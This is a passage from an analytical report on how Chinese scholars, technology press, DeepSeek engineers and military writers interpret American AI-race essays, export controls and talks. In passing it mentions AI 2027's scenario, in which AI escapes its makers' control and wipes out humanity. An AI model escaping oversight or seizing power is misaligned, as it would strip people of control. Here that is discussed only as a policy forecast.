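Two months after Di's essay, Li Xuan and Li Xing, who teach in Zhejiang and Guangdong, made a similar comparison in *China champions global AI cooperation while US pushes for dominance* (Li and Li, 2025), written for foreign readers on an official website about Chinese diplomacy. They wrote that the United States seeks the singularity "with an almost religious fervor" and fears that China might reach it first. Their account is so close to Di's, including the contrast with a pragmatic China, that it would be unwise to count it as an independent reading. They also define the singularity as the moment when AI equals or exceeds people in every field, which leaves out self-improvement, the main reason a short lead matters so much to Amodei.

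Rebecca Arcesati, who introduced the English translation of Di's essay, agrees that the American pursuit of superintelligence is "messianic". But she thinks that Xi's belief that AI can fix all of China's problems is "no less messianic" and that China may have an AI bubble of its own.

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University in Shanghai explains the same American behaviour without reference to religion. His essay appears in the Tsinghua collection *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He starts from the fact that nobody knows how to reach AGI, when it will come or what it will do to society. Washington has responded by relying on a few companies to advance the most capable models, while Beijing spreads AI through industry and builds the computing networks to support it. The American approach produces breakthroughs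 sooner but could lock the country into one technique. The Chinese approach is steadier but harder to coordinate, and it may not produce breakthroughs on a predictable schedule. Lu considers both approaches rational and neither superior.

Some Chinese scholars share the belief that Di finds so American. In Tsinghua's review of the year, *Inflection Point 2025* (An, Da and colleagues, 2025), An Gang argued much as Amodei does. He noted the expectation that AGI may emerge within five to ten years, and concluded that the technology race is "not a marathon but a 100-meter sprint" whose winners will then dominate the supply of products, services and even values.

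*America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025) took the opposite view of the race. Its author, Li Yan, was then director of technology and cyber security studies at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), the think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security. The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, is meant to speed up research by combining federal scientific data, the national laboratories' computers and automated experiments. American officials compared it to the Manhattan Project, a comparison Li Yan dismissed as "little more than a political rallying point". Li Yan argued that the builders of the atomic bomb had to solve a fixed set of physical and engineering problems in secret, whereas progress in AI comes from many places at once and spreads quickly, so no country can monopolise it and the contest will be long. Hendrycks and colleagues had also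 rejected the Manhattan Project as a model, but their reason was that they expected rivals to sabotage such a project.

### One premise under three presidents

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University makes the most careful case that the motive is power. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview published on 12 August, she divides American policy into three stages. During Trump's first term, officials restricted particular companies, such as Huawei, and transactions. Biden's officials instead identified what limits a country's AI and controlled each item they found, including chip designs, manufacturing equipment, software tools and the fast memory that AI chips need. In Trump's second term, Washington also wants other countries to adopt American models, chips and standards. Cai finds that all three stages rest on the premise that China is America's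 most important strategic competitor in AI.

Unlike Zhang's account, this premise explains why the controls began before the tech right reached office and survived a change of president. It fits the period from 2022 onwards much better than the first Trump term. Cai herself says that officials in that term treated AI as one strategic technology among several, and that the American AI Initiative of 2019 was not aimed specifically at China.

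Cai also describes American companies in more detail than the writers on the tech right do. She says they differ mainly because they make money in different ways. Nvidia wants to keep selling less advanced chips to China, because a ban would cost it revenue and encourage Chinese substitutes. Meta prefers open models. Start-ups fear safety rules that only large companies could afford. She describes Anthropic as one of the firms that put America's strategic advantage ahead of short-term revenue, which is kinder than Xiao's later judgement of Amodei. In her view, these companies all believe China is the main rival, but they disagree about how to compete and how much to sacrifice to do so.

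Cai's colleagues at Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance apply the theory to the chip sales that Washington now allows case by case. They deny that these sales amount to a softer policy, and say that Washington wants to keep the Chinese market without giving China a steady supply of computing power. They may well be right. But if bans and sales both count as evidence that America wants to hold China back, it is hard to say what Washington could do that would count against the theory.

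The explanations lead to different expectations. If profit drives the policy, Washington should relax controls that cost American companies more than they gain, as it did with the H20. If belief in the singularity drives it, a long stall in AI progress would make it much less urgent. If the motive is power, neither lost sales, slower progress nor a new president would change the goal. The record since 2022 supports Cai's view of the goal, though commercial pressure explains some of the exceptions. Tang Xinhua of Tsinghua agrees with Cai in a summary on the website China-US Focus, where he describes technological dominance as the core logic of American efforts to reshape the global order.

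### Plans to win the rest of the world

CICIR's president, Fu Xiaoqiang, wrote at the end of 2025 that "market appeal, technological innovation and institutional influence" were becoming the main measures of competition between states, according to The Star's *In the new world order, market power trumps military might* (2026). Di had already proposed a plan based on a similar idea. He argues that, of China and the United States, the country whose AI absorbs data and earns money from the more than six billion people living elsewhere will improve faster.

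Di therefore wants Beijing to use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. His list includes driverless cars, surgical systems and "military operational systems". He writes that China should approach these markets with a "land-grabbing" mentality, "even at a loss if necessary". He compares the use of free, open models to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside, and hopes that China will cut the price of AI the way its factories cut the price of manufactured goods.

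Di's plan has a gap, because a hospital that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers sends the developer neither data nor money. China would collect those only through products that stay connected to their makers, such as cars, robots and hosted services. *Beijing Cultural Review*'s editors admired DeepSeek partly because running its models locally eases worries about privacy, but Di's plan would work best if foreign customers gave up that advantage and used connected products.

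In *China's AI Gambit*, an essay of June 2025, Liu Shaoshan, the robotics researcher in Shenzhen, quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who told a Senate committee that the race would go to the country "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". Liu's model for this is how the United States spread TCP/IP, the set of rules by which computers exchange data over the internet. In March 1982 the US Defense Department made TCP/IP the standard for military communications and set 1 January 1983 as the date for the whole network to switch. Any computer that did not support it by then would lose its connection. The department also paid research groups to write TCP/IP software for the main types of computer, and this software went into a widely shared version of the Unix operating system. American engineers then led the bodies that maintained the rules.

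From this history and from the sociologist Everett Rogers's theory of how innovations spread, Liu derives four steps for China:

1. Build models close to the best American ones, so that technical pioneers will try them.
2. Publish the code, so that early users can test and adapt it.
3. Turn Chinese formats and interfaces into standards, to reach the cautious majority.
4. Send Chinese engineers and teachers abroad, especially to Belt and Road countries, to bring in everyone else.

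Liu's third and most original step is to go around the main international committee on AI standards, since China has little weight in the formal bodies. Chinese experts lead one of the committee's five working groups, and an American institute runs the secretariat. Under Liu's proposal, "code-as-standard", Chinese products would already contain the standard, and customers would adopt it by using them. He also wants a Chinese equivalent of Hugging Face and a state fund for open-source work. His institute develops the kind of open-source robotics software he wants the state to promote, so he has an interest in the advice.

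China may get less control than his history suggests. The United States gained a great deal from TCP/IP, but anyone may use the protocols, so Washington could not stop Beijing from building a censored internet on them. Open Chinese models could spread as widely and give Beijing equally little control over how people use them.

Di and Liu nonetheless recommend a form of Chinese dominance. Liu writes that technological leadership alone will not secure "a dominant position within the global technology system", and he wants China to become the "rule-maker". By the official Chinese definition, low prices are not hegemony, because they hold nobody back. It is harder to excuse using diplomatic pressure to make sales, or selling at a loss to take markets from competitors. Li and Li, writing for foreigners, described the same cheap open models as help for the Global South. Neither Di nor Liu speaks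 for the government. The 2025 Action Plan also promotes open-source communities and standards, but it contains nothing as blunt as a land grab.

Other Chinese scholars disagree with them. Cai says China should help countries such as France and Japan gain more choice and bargaining power, and should not replace their dependence on America with dependence on China. Huang, in *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, warns against "technological nationalism" and the pursuit of full autonomy. Huang Ping, who teaches at the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, thinks China's strength is commercialising AI, which requires open markets.

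In *Inflection Point 2025*, Dong Ting of Tsinghua questions what the great powers are competing for. She writes that nearly 70 per cent of people in rich economies use AI tools but under 10 per cent in poor ones do, so countries can find many new customers without taking them from each other. That weakens Di's case for rushing to capture markets. She adds that software depends less on common standards than hardware does, which counts against Liu's argument. She also rejects a simple comparison with the dot-com bubble, because today's investors are paying for infrastructure and demand is growing fast.

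### The case for talks

The best-known Chinese advocate of dialogue is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, she warned that AI could beat humankind if countries faced it separately, CGTN (2025) reported. She also said that American efforts to blockade China's technology had "poisoned the atmosphere for cooperation". Since October 2019, the centre's scholars have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

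Xiao Qian writes in *Inflection Point 2025* that such talks are hard to turn into agreements partly because Western governments tend to think rules and transparency gradually create trust, whereas Chinese officials usually want trust before they cooperate. When trust is low, Beijing may see more risk than benefit in a formal arrangement on a sensitive technology. Xiao proposes that the two governments instead aim for a shared understanding of risk. They could tell each other about serious AI failures and keep a crisis channel open without trusting each other's wider intentions.

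Cai's proposals are similar. She rules out early cooperation on advanced chips, training data and the core abilities of models. She favours joint work on dangers that cross borders, provided neither side has to reveal its most sensitive technology. The two countries could, for instance, develop common methods for testing whether a model makes biological weapons easier to build, and agree not to use AI to attack hospitals or power grids. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua scholar, would start from the principle Xi and Biden accepted in November 2024, that people must control the use of nuclear weapons. He wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt it too, but considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

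Most of this advice would require more of Washington than of Beijing. In 2026 Xiao called for a "shift in mindset" in the United States and praised China's repeated openness to dialogue. In another, more critical text on its website, the centre (CISS) acknowledges that Beijing has not publicly set out a clear agenda for the new government talks, and so leaves Washington to propose many of the topics.

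### Cooperation through struggle

*The Evolving World and the Right Way to China-US Coexistence*, CICIR's main work of 2026 on relations with the United States, makes cooperation depend on a contest. CICIR published it on 13 May, the day Trump arrived in Beijing. Zenel Garcia, who teaches at the US Army War College, compared the Chinese and English versions in *Lost in Translation* (2026). He found that the work's central term is "strategic stalemate", which Mao used in his 1938 lectures on protracted war. In Mao's account, the weaker side survives the stronger side's offensive, gathers strength during a stalemate, and then counterattacks.

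CICIR's analysts place the present in the second phase and write that the stalemate has grown from "initial" to "comprehensive", with the balance moving in China's favour. They do not name a third phase. Garcia concludes that Beijing sees stability as something to win through struggle and then use, and that Washington should not mistake it for a change in Beijing's attitude. Fu Ying's work suggests that the shared danger of AI would bring the two sides together, whereas CICIR's analysts say Washington cooperates because China has shown that pressure does not work.

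Garcia treats the report as close to an official assessment, because CICIR writes for the Party body that sets foreign policy. This is reasonable, but CICIR released the report in two languages on the morning of a summit, so it was also a message to the visitors. Garcia also suggests that the term came from the intelligence apparatus, since diplomats did not repeat it. But Di, a university professor, had written of a "strategic stalemate" over chips eight months earlier, and forecast a "strategic counterattack phase" within five years. Li Yan called the AI contest a "protracted war" in December. This vocabulary was already common among Chinese scholars, so its appearance in CICIR's report is weaker evidence of secret planning than Garcia supposes.

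Cai, who does not use Mao's scheme, is less confident about where the pressure will lead. She expects American restrictions to raise Chinese companies' costs first, encourage substitutes later, and produce a leap in capability only after a long time, if at all. She says the restrictions could make the technology gap permanent if China responds with duplicate projects and poor substitutes. She notes that American private investment in AI in 2025 was about 23 times China's, though the figure leaves out Chinese state funds.

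The release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 also complicated CICIR's view that the contest was balanced. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), Li Yan warned that the breakthrough and the concentration of power in a few technology giants could intensify geopolitical competition. Six months earlier, Li had stressed that technology spreads too easily for anyone to monopolise.

### Do they misread Washington?

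Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist at George Washington University who writes ChinAI, thinks Chinese thinkers misperceive American technology strategy. He objected to the "overly crude comparisons" in the *Beijing Cultural Review* commentary when he introduced Lu's summary of it, and he referred readers to his earlier work on a "misperception spiral" between the two countries. He still considered the magazine influential enough to be worth understanding.

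Other essays support his view. Xiao calls Michael Kratsios the former chief executive of Scale AI, but Kratsios was its managing director, and Alexandr Wang ran the company. Zhang writes as if investors and companies shared a single policy on China, though they fought each other over chips. Di quotes an unnamed "American strategist" as saying that America would rely on Chinese Americans to defeat the Chinese, but his translators could not find a source for the quotation. He also attributes China's strength in algorithms to an ethnic gift for mathematics. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University, by contrast, was too optimistic. In January 2025 he expected Trump to seek a fresh start with China, according to China-US Focus, but within months the two countries were in a tariff war.

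Most of these scholars share the mistake of describing the United States as more united than it is, whether by capital, faith or the tech right. Cai is the clearest exception. She warns against sorting American departments into hawks and doves, and says that the Treasury worries about finance, the Pentagon about military uses and the Commerce Department about lost markets. She worked from public sources that her colleagues could also read, so a lack of information does not explain their misreading.

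Ding finds misreadings on the American side too. In May 2026, Anthropic assumed that if Chinese models caught up with American ones, China would be better at using them. Ding replied in ChinAI that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. This also counts against Di, who almost takes for granted that China is better at applying AI. Ding's evidence comes from earlier technologies such as electricity, which took decades to change armies and economies. He only briefly discusses AI that speeds up its own development, though the American argument depends on that possibility.

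### Censorship and selection

Chinese scholars disagree in public about AGI, self-sufficiency, exports and talks, so censorship has left them room to debate these subjects. It has probably removed the argument that Americans may have good reason to fear the Party's use of advanced AI, which none of these authors makes. Qi Haotian comes closest, writing in Tsinghua's 2026 collection that each side wants to change the military balance in its own favour, not merely to preserve it. Semafor reported one expert's view that nationalist narratives have displaced Western scholarly frameworks in Chinese universities and encouraged a "dangerous new overconfidence" about American decline.

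Translators then choose among what remains, and they have reason to prefer bold pieces. ChinAI's readers vote on which article it should translate, and the *Beijing Cultural Review* commentary won by the largest margin in almost 20 rounds. Sinification, the newsletter that translated Di and Liu, put Di's call to use "all available tools" at the top of his essay. It comes near the end of the original, after long passages about bubbles, unemployment and the future of universities. Sinification's editors say in a note to Sinocism's *Advantage Does Not Equal Victory* (2026) that they choose which points to highlight and what each summary emphasizes.

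English-language articles by Chinese scholars lean the other way. Xiao, Zhang and Li Yan all published in China-US Focus, which a Hong Kong foundation runs for foreign readers, and the Tsinghua collections serve a similar audience. Scholars writing for these readers have good reason to stress dialogue. Garcia found that even the same CICIR text differs between languages: the Chinese version has "seeking cooperation through struggle", while the English version has "struggle as a tool for cooperation and stability". Someone who reads only the translated essays will probably overestimate how many Chinese scholars want a land grab, while someone who reads only the English articles will probably underestimate the number.

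## How have China's technology press and AI researchers received the essays?

Up to the spring of 2026, most Chinese technology writers who covered the American essays reported the warnings about AI without taking sides and left out much of what the authors had written about China. Engineers who read the essays in English or in a full translation did see those passages, and many thought Amodei's argument was petty or self-serving. In September 2026, a DeepSeek engineer wrote that Anthropic was the company he least wanted to control the most advanced AI.

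### What the technology press reported

In *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, Calvin Duff (2026) examined more than 60 mainland Chinese items about four Western texts. AI Frontiers, an online AI policy magazine, published the study on 18 May. Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who learned written Chinese for a posting to Hong Kong, collected the items during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. He recorded whether the writers took a position on the text they discussed and whether they mentioned competition between the United States and China.

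Three of the texts were Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks and colleagues, and Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. The fourth was *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, an American company and a Chinese one called DeepCent race to build superintelligence, and Chinese spies steal the American company's model. In one of the story's two endings, AI wipes out humanity.

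| Text | Chinese articles | Estimated readership | Share mentioning US-China competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | over 20 | over 1 million | 60 per cent |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | over 20 | over 1 million | 18 per cent |
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | hundreds of thousands | no separate figure |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | hundreds of thousands | no separate figure |

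Of the 61 items Duff calls primary sources, 85 per cent were neutral, meaning the writer took no position on the essay's content. Duff describes the general pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement". The figure supports "serious" better than "sympathetic", because an editor who disagrees with an essay may still summarise it without comment.

Some of the coverage was warm. AI Era, which has millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, summarised *The Adolescence of Technology* the day after it appeared. It described Amodei as "gentle and elegant" and compared the powers that AI would bring to a sword of Damocles. On Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, one user likened humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car has already gone over a cliff.

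State bodies took little part in the discussion. The Paper, a state-owned news site, carried articles on *AI 2027* and on Amodei's essay, and a state-backed think tank discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. Commercial outlets such as Sina Finance and Wallstreetcn, along with WeChat accounts, published most of the rest. *Situational Awareness* drew new coverage about a year after its release, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund reported high returns, so some of its readers were probably more interested in his investments than in his views on China.

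The readership estimates are rough. Most of the items had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. Each click counts as a view, so an enthusiast who clicked on several summaries of the same essay may have been counted more than once.

### What the writers left out

Competition between the United States and China is a central theme of all four texts, but only 43 per cent of the sources mentioned it, nearly always in passing. For *The Adolescence of Technology*, the share was 18 per cent, or about four articles. The other articles on that essay did not mention that Amodei saw a contest between the two countries or that he wanted a military lead.

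The higher figure for *AI 2027* probably reflects its plot, which centers on a race between two countries. A summary without China would have obvious gaps, whereas a writer can describe Amodei's chapters on the misuse of AI in general terms and still make sense.

Duff gives examples of writers generalizing or cutting Amodei's references to the Chinese government and the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). The account 硅星GenAI wrote of "misuse for seizing power" where Amodei had written specifically about the Chinese government. A headhunting firm translated the essay and changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Wallstreetcn published a nearly complete translation, omitting only the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. It kept Amodei's general account of how authoritarian governments could misuse AI, which an alert reader could apply to China.

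The fullest example of rewriting concerns *AI 2027*. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, analyses nine Chinese items, most of them from the first few days after the scenario's release. AI Era published an article less than a day after the release, and Sina Finance and The Paper republished it. The article's eight-step timeline runs from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to an AI consolidating its power in December 2027, and none of the steps mentions China. A user of the video site Bilibili posted the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors. This left out the parts on the race with China and on AI escaping its makers' control, so the uploader may have been avoiding more than geopolitics, or may simply have stopped there.

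Many Chinese readers therefore read the American warnings about AI without the call for superiority over China. Duff's figures do not show how many, because he counts articles rather than readers, and an article that mentioned the rivalry may have had far more readers than one that did not. Anyone in China who knew English could also read the originals.

### Who made the cuts?

Duff thinks that individual writers and editors made most of the cuts, and follows the LessWrong post in calling this self-censorship. A Chinese writer who repeats that the Party is a danger to the world may lose his account or worse, so he removes the sentence before anyone asks him to. If the censors had wanted to keep these ideas out of China, they would presumably have blocked the original essays. Some writers also discussed the rivalry, which would be hard to explain if the authorities had ordered everyone to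 avoid it.

Those writers took precautions or had few readers. One blogger covered Chinese espionage and even Taiwan, but presented *AI 2027* as "a science fiction article", and the post had 24 views after two weeks. Another, who may not live in China, called the country "East Big" throughout and posted on a foreign blogging platform that is often blocked there.

Amodei's interview with Jordan Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk* on 5 February 2025, suggests that the caution was reasonable but the limits were uneven. Amodei said he was concerned about authoritarian government, not China as a country, and would think differently if China had liberalised. Schneider joked that the interview would not go viral in China after that. Several WeChat accounts nonetheless translated it in full, according to ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek*. One translation that included the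 exchange disappeared from WeChat, but others that included it stayed up.

Duff's second explanation is that readers of technology news care more about new models than about geopolitics. This would also account for the weak coverage of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is mostly about deterrence between states. But Zhihu users were willing to discuss geopolitics. A thread there about *AI 2027* had 155,480 views within two weeks, and the most persistent complaint in it was that the scenario was biased against China. One user asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when, by his figure, 28 per cent of the company's staff were Chinese immigrants. Others suspected that the forecast was meant to influence American policy. The thread suggests that Chinese readers were not simply bored by the subject, though its participants had chosen to join it and may not resemble AI Era's millions of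 followers.

Duff's design has other limits. He worked largely alone, on a project his supervisor suggested, and his article does not give his search terms or his rules for calling an item neutral. He could count only items that were still online. The 61 items are also less independent than they look. Several early Chinese articles on *AI 2027* give its length as 76 pages instead of 71, so the writers were copying from one another and may have copied the omissions too.

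Duff's choice of texts matters more, because it leaves out Amodei's entente essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and his *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Chinese writers could hardly remove China from the DeepSeek essay, which is about a Chinese company, so a sample that included it would almost certainly contain more about the rivalry, and probably more hostility.

### The engineers' reply to the DeepSeek essay

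Amodei's essay on DeepSeek may have received even more attention in China than in the United States, according to Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. The newsletter's writer, a policy specialist, belongs to WeChat groups with Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors. Many of them thought Amodei was partly right but had left out inconvenient facts, and that the essay was "small-minded". One wrote that blowing out someone else's candle would not make Amodei's own shine brighter. An engineer said Altman, Zuckerberg, Wang and Amodei were all calling for restrictions on Chinese AI, and concluded that the idealistic pursuit of the technology was "long gone".

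Another engineer, whom the newsletter does not name, wrote a point-by-point rebuttal that circulated widely. He argued that any team with enough money and good engineers could have reached DeepSeek's level in 2024 or 2025, because the steps were already known: cut costs, build larger models, then improve their reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. He said DeepSeek had pushed existing techniques to their limits without inventing new mathematics. Amodei had said something similar when he argued that falling costs were normal in AI.

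The engineer applied the same reasoning to OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek had trained on ChatGPT's answers, a practice called distillation. He replied that DeepSeek could have built R1-Zero, an early version of its reasoning model, without any of OpenAI's data, because the necessary papers, code and methods were public. His argument does not establish whether DeepSeek did so.

His main disagreement with Amodei was over export controls. He accepted that they made advanced chips harder to get and might delay some Chinese breakthroughs. But he thought that in the long run, capital markets, supply chains and Chinese alternatives to American hardware would make it impossible to seal China off. He saw AI as less like nuclear weapons than like energy or cloud computing, industries in which many countries end up with the infrastructure. He expected the technology to keep spreading whether the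 world in 2027 was, in Amodei's terms, "unipolar" or "bipolar".

Later evidence only partly supports the engineer. By July 2026 Chinese companies were releasing models that competed with American ones, but alternative hardware was coming slowly, and Huawei was still far behind Nvidia. The engineer's concession that the controls could cause a delay is also significant, because Amodei needed them to work only long enough for a temporary lead to become decisive. The engineer restated Amodei's argument accurately but answered it only by repeating that diffusion was irreversible.

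Other Chinese commentators were less interested in the economics. After the *ChinaTalk* interview, a WeChat account called AI趋势全天候 agreed that safety was important but warned against people who used it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony", 17 months before the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of AI hegemonism. Another account accused Amodei of double standards for calling DeepSeek unsafe while inviting its staff to work in America. A third, an investment blog, summarised his position in three points: America must stay ahead, containing China matters more than safety, and any talks will be on Western terms. The second point is unfair to him, because he argued that a lead would give American companies time to work on safety. ChinaTalk picked these examples from reactions its staff happened to see. They show that informed Chinese readers knew of Amodei's views on China in early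 2025, but not how many readers objected.

### Liu Shengyu's post

Shortly after midnight on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, a DeepSeek engineer named Liu Shengyu published an essay on his personal WeChat blog whose title means "I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday". Liu had joined the company in April 2025 from Peking University, where he had captained the supercomputing team. The Wallstreetcn reporter 龙 reprinted the essay in *DeepSeek核心工程师长文刷屏：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》* and reported that it had topped Zhihu's list of popular topics. The WeChat version had more than 100,000 reads.

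Most of what Liu wrote has nothing to do with the United States. He writes kernels, the short programs that make a chip carry out a particular calculation as fast as possible, and he had just written the most important one for DeepSeek V4.1. He expected AI to write kernels as well as he could within six months or a year. He would keep a job, but as a "mecha pilot" who steers AI agents. He compared himself to a master knitter after the arrival of the knitting machine. The better his kernels were, the faster DeepSeek could train the model that would replace him. He carried on partly because he enjoyed the work, and partly because other companies would build such a model anyway, so he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race".

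Near the end he describes two possible futures. One is communism, in which AI makes everyone better off. The other is *Cyberpunk 2077*, a video game set in a world run by corporations, where a tiny minority has the best AI and everyone else makes do with weak versions. He asks readers to guess which would follow if Anthropic always had the most advanced AI. He trusts neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to supply such AI openly and cheaply to everyone, and he especially does not want Anthropic to have it. "To put it dramatically", he writes, that would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He says he stays at DeepSeek because its open models might pull the world back a little from the second future.

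The comparison is grotesque, but the reasoning behind it is close to Amodei's. Both men think whoever controls the most advanced AI may be able to dominate everyone else, both explain the danger by comparing AI to nuclear weapons, and each works for a company he considers the safer owner. But Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, while Liu mentions only companies. Liu does not discuss what the Party might do with such a system, and could not safely have done so. His remedy is also incomplete, because a published model is of limited use to people without the computing power to run it.

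Liu does not mention Amodei, export controls or the American government, but others made the connection. *“我希望革我自己命的人是我自己”，DeepSeek工程师拥抱AI加速恐惧*, a column republished by the technology site DoNews, presented the essay as an attack on the "slowdown consensus" of Amodei and Altman. It added that slowing down protects the leader and is suicide for the pursuer. The column fairly summarizes a common Chinese objection to Amodei's plan, but Liu did not make that argument.

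On the evening of 15 September, Liu published a clarification. He explained that he had wanted to say goodbye to the years when he wrote kernels by hand, not to stress how open DeepSeek was or how unlikeable Anthropic was. He added that the essay expressed his personal views, not his company's (杨, 2026, *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议*). He did not retract what he had written about Anthropic.

Chinese editors softened this text too. A repost on the Phoenix news portal, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek算子负责人：《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》* (2026), paraphrased the comparison, changing Anthropic to "a certain closed-source company" and Hitler to "extremist forces", though it attached an image of the original. 杨 quoted the sentence about not wanting Anthropic to have the most advanced AI but left out the comparison that followed. Liu himself had replaced characters in "Hitler" and "atomic bomb" with asterisks, presumably to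 get past automatic filters. None of these changes involved a reference to the Party, so some of the cuts Duff found may come from a general habit of removing whatever might cause trouble, including abuse of Americans.

### Are Chinese technologists turning hostile?

Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, argues that they are. She wrote the article for *ChinaTalk* four days after Liu's post and relies mainly on the response to it. She found the comments "overwhelmingly supportive" on Zhihu, on the social network Xiaohongshu and under the post itself. People called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and "barely human", and dismissed Amodei's warnings about AI as alarmism. Several prominent outlets, including the state-owned Yicai, covered Liu sympathetically. DeepSeek did not endorse the post, and Zhang writes that it did not ask Liu to remove it.

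Zhang distinguishes between two groups of Chinese readers. Political analysts in Beijing have long expected a coordinated American plot, so they look for it in balance sheets and opinion polls, and often miss that the Americans sincerely hold their beliefs and disagree among themselves. Technologists grew up in an international profession and assumed that their American colleagues shared their ideals and business sense. They are furious to discover that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. Zhang considers the technologists' change of view more serious, because they know American AI researchers best and are beginning to think that only anti-Chinese ideology motivates those researchers.

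She also describes a conversation at a machine learning conference in Seoul that summer, in which she explained Amodei's case for a democratic lead to a Chinese attendee who read technical papers and travelled widely. He was baffled and could hardly believe that there was nothing more to the argument. This is only one conversation, but it fits Duff's finding. A well-informed person could follow Chinese coverage of Amodei closely and still not learn what he thought about China.

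The praise for Liu is weak evidence about Chinese technologists in general. Zhang reports the tone of the comments without a count, and the people who comment on a viral post are mostly those it moved. Many of Liu's readers came for his lament about a lost craft, which would move programmers in any country. Censorship also favours Anthropic's critics, since a Chinese user can call the company fascist at little risk but would be in danger for defending Amodei's view of the Party. Duff's sample is much better evidence of what the technology press published, but he studied articles, which may be neutral even when their readers are angry.

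Duff's sample cannot refute Zhang's claim, because he published it four months before Liu's post. It also predates Amodei's call for a slowdown, the American agencies' advisory on distillation, and the *Global Times* attacks on Amodei in September. Duff concluded in May that China had no coherent state-led narrative about advanced AI, but the *Global Times* attacks have made that conclusion less secure. Someone could test Zhang's claim by applying Duff's method to the Chinese coverage of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If technologists have turned against the American laboratories, far fewer than 85 per cent of the articles should be neutral.

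Some of what Zhang describes began earlier than she suggests. Engineers were already calling Amodei small-minded in early 2025, and Zhihu users were complaining of anti-China bias that April. The language in 2026 is harsher, but nobody has measured the same group's views twice, so the change may come from a larger audience or from one engineer's dramatic comparisons.

If attitudes have hardened, the essays may not be the main cause. By the time Liu wrote, Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned customers and accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude, and the American agencies had just repeated the distillation charge. A DeepSeek engineer could resent all this without having read about the entente strategy. Engineers do not make Beijing's policy, so such resentment may not affect it, but it could make Chinese researchers less willing to work with American ones.

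## How do Chinese military writers read American AI ambitions?

Chinese military writers follow American AI closely, but they focus mostly on the Pentagon's plans and the wars in which American forces use AI, not on the essays that annoyed Chinese engineers. They usually cite the American example to argue that China is behind and must hurry. Few of them write about superintelligence. Chinese diplomats ask every country not to seek "absolute military advantage", while China's armed forces work on the same technologies as the Pentagon.

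### The study of 140 articles

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a content analysis in Lancaster University's repository, covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, totaling more than 800,000 characters. These are all the articles in CNKI, China's largest academic database, with both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military") in their titles. Most of their authors work at military institutes, universities and companies. The study is based on a reading of every article and word counts from Weiciyun, a Chinese text-analysis program. It does not report sorting the articles into categories such as "alarmed" or "calm", so its claims about their mood depend on selected quotations.

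Ninety of the 140 articles, or 64 per cent, mention the United States. "USA" is among the 20 most frequent words, excluding "AI", "intelligent" and "military", and it appears more often than all other countries combined. These counts measure how much attention the articles give the United States, not whether the writers fear it. The words most often next to "USA" include "military", "research" and "publishes", so many of the mentions are probably reports of American plans. A few long surveys of American weapons could also account for a large share of the mentions.

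In the earliest article, published in 1988 and about decision-support software, Qian Xiaojiang called for "some sense of urgency" because the Americans were advancing quickly. Little followed until 2015, shortly after Chuck Hagel, then the US defence secretary, announced the "Third Offset", a strategy for using new technology to preserve America's military lead. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the White House published two reports on AI. China's State Council issued its own AI plan in July 2017. The study concludes that Beijing was emulating Washington. The order of events is consistent with that conclusion, though the study acknowledges that some Chinese AI initiatives began before 2016.

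Nearly all the writers expect AI to transform war, and some foresee battles in which machines kill people automatically. Li Hao and Du Yanbo dissented in 2022, warning that reforms based on a vague idea of AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Such caution is rare in the sample, perhaps because people who choose to write about military AI tend to believe in it.

The writers are gloomy about China's gap with the United States. One group called China's progress in military AI "relatively lagging behind", and another article ranked China behind the United States, Israel and Russia in practical use. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the Americans were striving to widen the gap and that China "urgently needs to catch up". His employer supplies the armed forces and would gain from the programme he recommended, so his alarm deserves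 the same scrutiny as Amodei's calls for chip controls. The study contrasts these writers, who want to narrow a gap, with Americans who fear losing a race.

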